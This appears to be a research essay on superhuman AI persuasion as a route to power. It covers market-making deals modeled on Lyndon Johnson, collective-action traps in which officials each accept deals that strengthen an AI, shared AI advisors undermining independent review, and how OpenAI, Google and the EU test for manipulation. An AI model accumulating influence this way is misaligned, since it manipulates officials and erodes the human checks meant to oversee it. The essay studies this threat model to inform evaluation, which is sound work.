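The argument doesn't depend on persuasion being a single ability. Linch includes one-on-one persuasion, mass persuasion and persuasion that involves several AI systems, and a developer could in principle train an AI separately for each. The weak evidence for transfer is a reason not to infer one skill from the other, but even with no transfer, an AI might end up better than humans at both public speaking and private negotiation.

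Linch also worries about harms short of a takeover. People with false beliefs could make worse decisions as AI becomes more powerful, and AI could fix in place preferences that people would have abandoned after more thought. Both harms would probably involve influencing the public as well as leaders.

Current AI is still far from this level, by Linch's own estimate. Businesses that depend on persuasion have adopted language models at about the normal rate for white-collar work, whereas software engineers have adopted them very quickly. If AI already matched professionals at most of what salespeople and negotiators do, we would expect those businesses to have adopted it about as quickly as software engineers did. Employers may be slow to notice a useful tool, but that is less likely in sales, where success is unusually easy to count.

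The timing is uncertain too. After the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was accelerating AI research, Linch thought it somewhat less likely than before that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI research is fully automated. If automated research comes first, the AI systems it produces may have other ways to gain power and so depend less on persuasion. They would probably also be better at persuasion, so this order of events affects when persuasion becomes dangerous more than whether it does.

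### Deals that benefit both sides

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. A very capable AI could be far better than any human at finding actions that help both the other person and itself. Binder treats this honest, non-manipulative persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive such an AI could be, since it could also use other methods.

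One persuader and one official may have little to offer each other. Binder therefore compares the most effective persuaders to market makers, financial firms that buy shares from some people, sell them to others and keep part of the difference. A persuader at the center of a network can arrange trades between people who would never have found each other, and gain influence in return.

Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate. The Democratic leader had little formal power, and Johnson's two predecessors had lost their seats. Johnson noticed that the Senate allocated its 203 committee seats largely by seniority, which often put senators on committees they didn't want. He persuaded them to swap, and the senators who benefited knew he had helped them. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. He accumulated immense power even though many senators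 disliked and distrusted him.

Ten people form 45 pairs, but a thousand form 499,500, which is too many for any human to keep track of what each pair might trade. An AI could search far more of the possible trades and explain each offer to the person concerned. With each deal, it would also learn more about what people want.

An expert who can check an offer has more reason to accept a good one than a layperson who has to guess, which seriously challenges the idea that experts are hard to persuade. Physicians accepted the pharmacists' advice partly because it was sound, and the mathematical physicists accepted OpenAI's proof because it passed their tests. A persuader with something valuable to offer might do at least as well with specialists as with the public, and trust would matter less because specialists could check the offer themselves.

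People can also end up worse off after a series of deals, even if each of them was right to accept their own. Suppose 100 officials can each make a deal with an AI. Each deal gives the official who accepts it 5 points, but it also gives the AI a little more power, which takes 0.1 points from all 100 officials. Accepting leaves an official 4.9 points better off, whatever the others do. If everyone accepts, each official gains 5 points and loses 10, ending up 5 points worse off. No one has been deceived, and any official who refuses gives up 5 points to prevent 1 percent of the damage.

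Binder suggests that competition could limit this, because rival AI systems would have to offer better terms. People might also have their own AI to compare offers and negotiate. But a slightly better system could find better trades and use the gains to improve further, until it had no real competitors.

The method has limits when there is a direct conflict. If a drug is dangerous, no honest evidence will show the toxicologist that approving it is safe. A general who values constitutional government above any promotion may have nothing to gain from a coup. Johnson is also just one extraordinary politician, remembered because he succeeded, and others may have tried the same thing and failed. Binder's argument seems strongest for officials and company leaders, who make deals all the time and can usually do so legally. There may be no wrongdoing for anyone to report, which would make d in the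 model close to zero.

### Will access, trust and institutions hold?

One reason not to be alarmed is that nobody has found much successful AI manipulation outside the laboratory. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites influence operations that failed to spread and says that only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. The classification presumably missed some AI content, and evidence about public posts doesn't cover private conversations with officials.

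The same review gives theoretical reasons why manipulation may be harder in the real world than in experiments. People have more to lose by changing their minds when the decision is real, and they hear competing views that weaken the effect of any one source. The cost of reaching people is another obstacle, but it matters mainly for elections.

Real stakes and competing views matter even more for officials and specialists, who can lose their jobs over a bad decision and have colleagues paid to disagree with them. They also have institutions behind them. If three reviewers must all approve something and a persuader has a 20 percent chance with each, the chance of convincing all three is

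0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

That calculation works only if the reviewers judge independently. If all three ask the same AI system for advice and it gives them the same misleading answer, they are likely to fail together, so the chance that all three fail could approach 20 percent. An organization might still require every signature but lose most of the protection the signatures used to provide.

Access and trust are therefore strong obstacles for a stranger's AI, which has to get a meeting and explain who sent it, but much weaker ones for a system that officials already use every day. Such a system would not need a champion debater's skill, since many of its users would accept its advice without an argument. But it would still have trouble with claims that someone tests independently, and if discovered, it could lose the trust of all its users at once.

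### How companies and official bodies treat the risk

OpenAI made persuasion one of four risk categories to track in the December 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests for severe dangers. The others were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy.

In one of OpenAI's tests from that period, as Linch describes it, models wrote arguments like those on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and contractors rated GPT-4o's at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When GPT-4o argued on the forum itself in the unauthorized Zurich experiment, it apparently reached the 98th percentile. The test measured ratings of quality and the experiment measured changes of mind, so the gap may not mean that OpenAI's test underestimated the model. It does suggest that such ratings are a poor substitute for observing real conversations.

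In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

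The new version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. Mass persuasion could easily fail the last test, since opinion shifts slowly and opponents can respond. But a successful seizure of power might be both sudden and impossible to reverse. A company could reasonably treat the two differently, and a single category called "persuasion" makes that hard.

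In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi called this the one big change that was definitely unacceptable. He noted that persuasion had not even become a research category, OpenAI's label for risks it is still studying. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators.

The topic came back for legal reasons in May 2026, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy, so the emphasis is on mass influence. The document sets out levels of risk for the other three categories but not for manipulation,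 and describes the company's approach as exploratory. When OpenAI (2026) released it, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be a better way to address manipulation than testing beforehand. That makes sense for an influence operation, which tends to leave many similar posts or accounts for investigators to find. Monitoring is less reassuring for a single long conversation with a minister, which may look like ordinary use until the minister has acted.

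Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a threshold, which Google calls exploratory, for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. The framework recommends only moderate security for such models, on the grounds that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons apply much better to swaying an election than to carrying out a coup.

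Google DeepMind bases its manipulation tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the experiments as a way to simulate misuse in high-stakes areas and says the company has released the materials so that others can repeat the method. The participants were members of the public. King says Google DeepMind is exploring how to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs and plans to study audio, video and AI agents, but doesn't mention testing specialists.

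The European Union comes closest to recognizing both kinds of target. Its code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily, is a way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, defines harmful manipulation as distorting behavior or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy. Companies that follow the code must always assess this risk, along with the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

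The code has detailed rules on who should carry out tests. Evaluators might have a doctorate, have developed a widely used test or have three years of relevant work experience, and the company usually has to bring in outside evaluators as well. But the code has no comparable rule on whom the model should try to persuade in those tests. A company could therefore assess the risk to "high-stakes decision-makers" by testing the model on paid survey participants. A strict regulator might object, because the code also requires tests to have external validity, meaning that their results should hold outside the test.

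The code suggests at least 20 business days as enough time to prepare and run most evaluations. That may be enough for an experiment on single conversations, but it is too short to learn whether an AI could win an official's trust over a year.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews evidence and sets no rules for companies, says AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans and can match experts at writing persuasive text. That judgment predates the contests in which AI beat champion debaters in conversation. The report covers both political influence and the use of AI to defraud individuals, but its summary of seven representative experiments describes none as a test of specialists on their own subject. It also says people who know a lot about AI are just as easily deceived as others, but that finding is about knowledge of AI, while a toxicologist's advantage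 is knowledge of the drug being discussed.

None of these documents requires or reports a test of whether AI can persuade experts. The omission is partly understandable, because it would be unethical to try to talk real officials into harmful decisions, and specialists are expensive and hard to recruit. But researchers have already given physicians false advice about fictitious patients without harming anyone. In a similar experiment, specialists could form a view on a made-up case in their own field, and an AI could then argue against that view for several days while they were free to look things up and consult colleagues. The same AI could also make the same case to laypeople, to show how much of its success with the public carries over to specialists.
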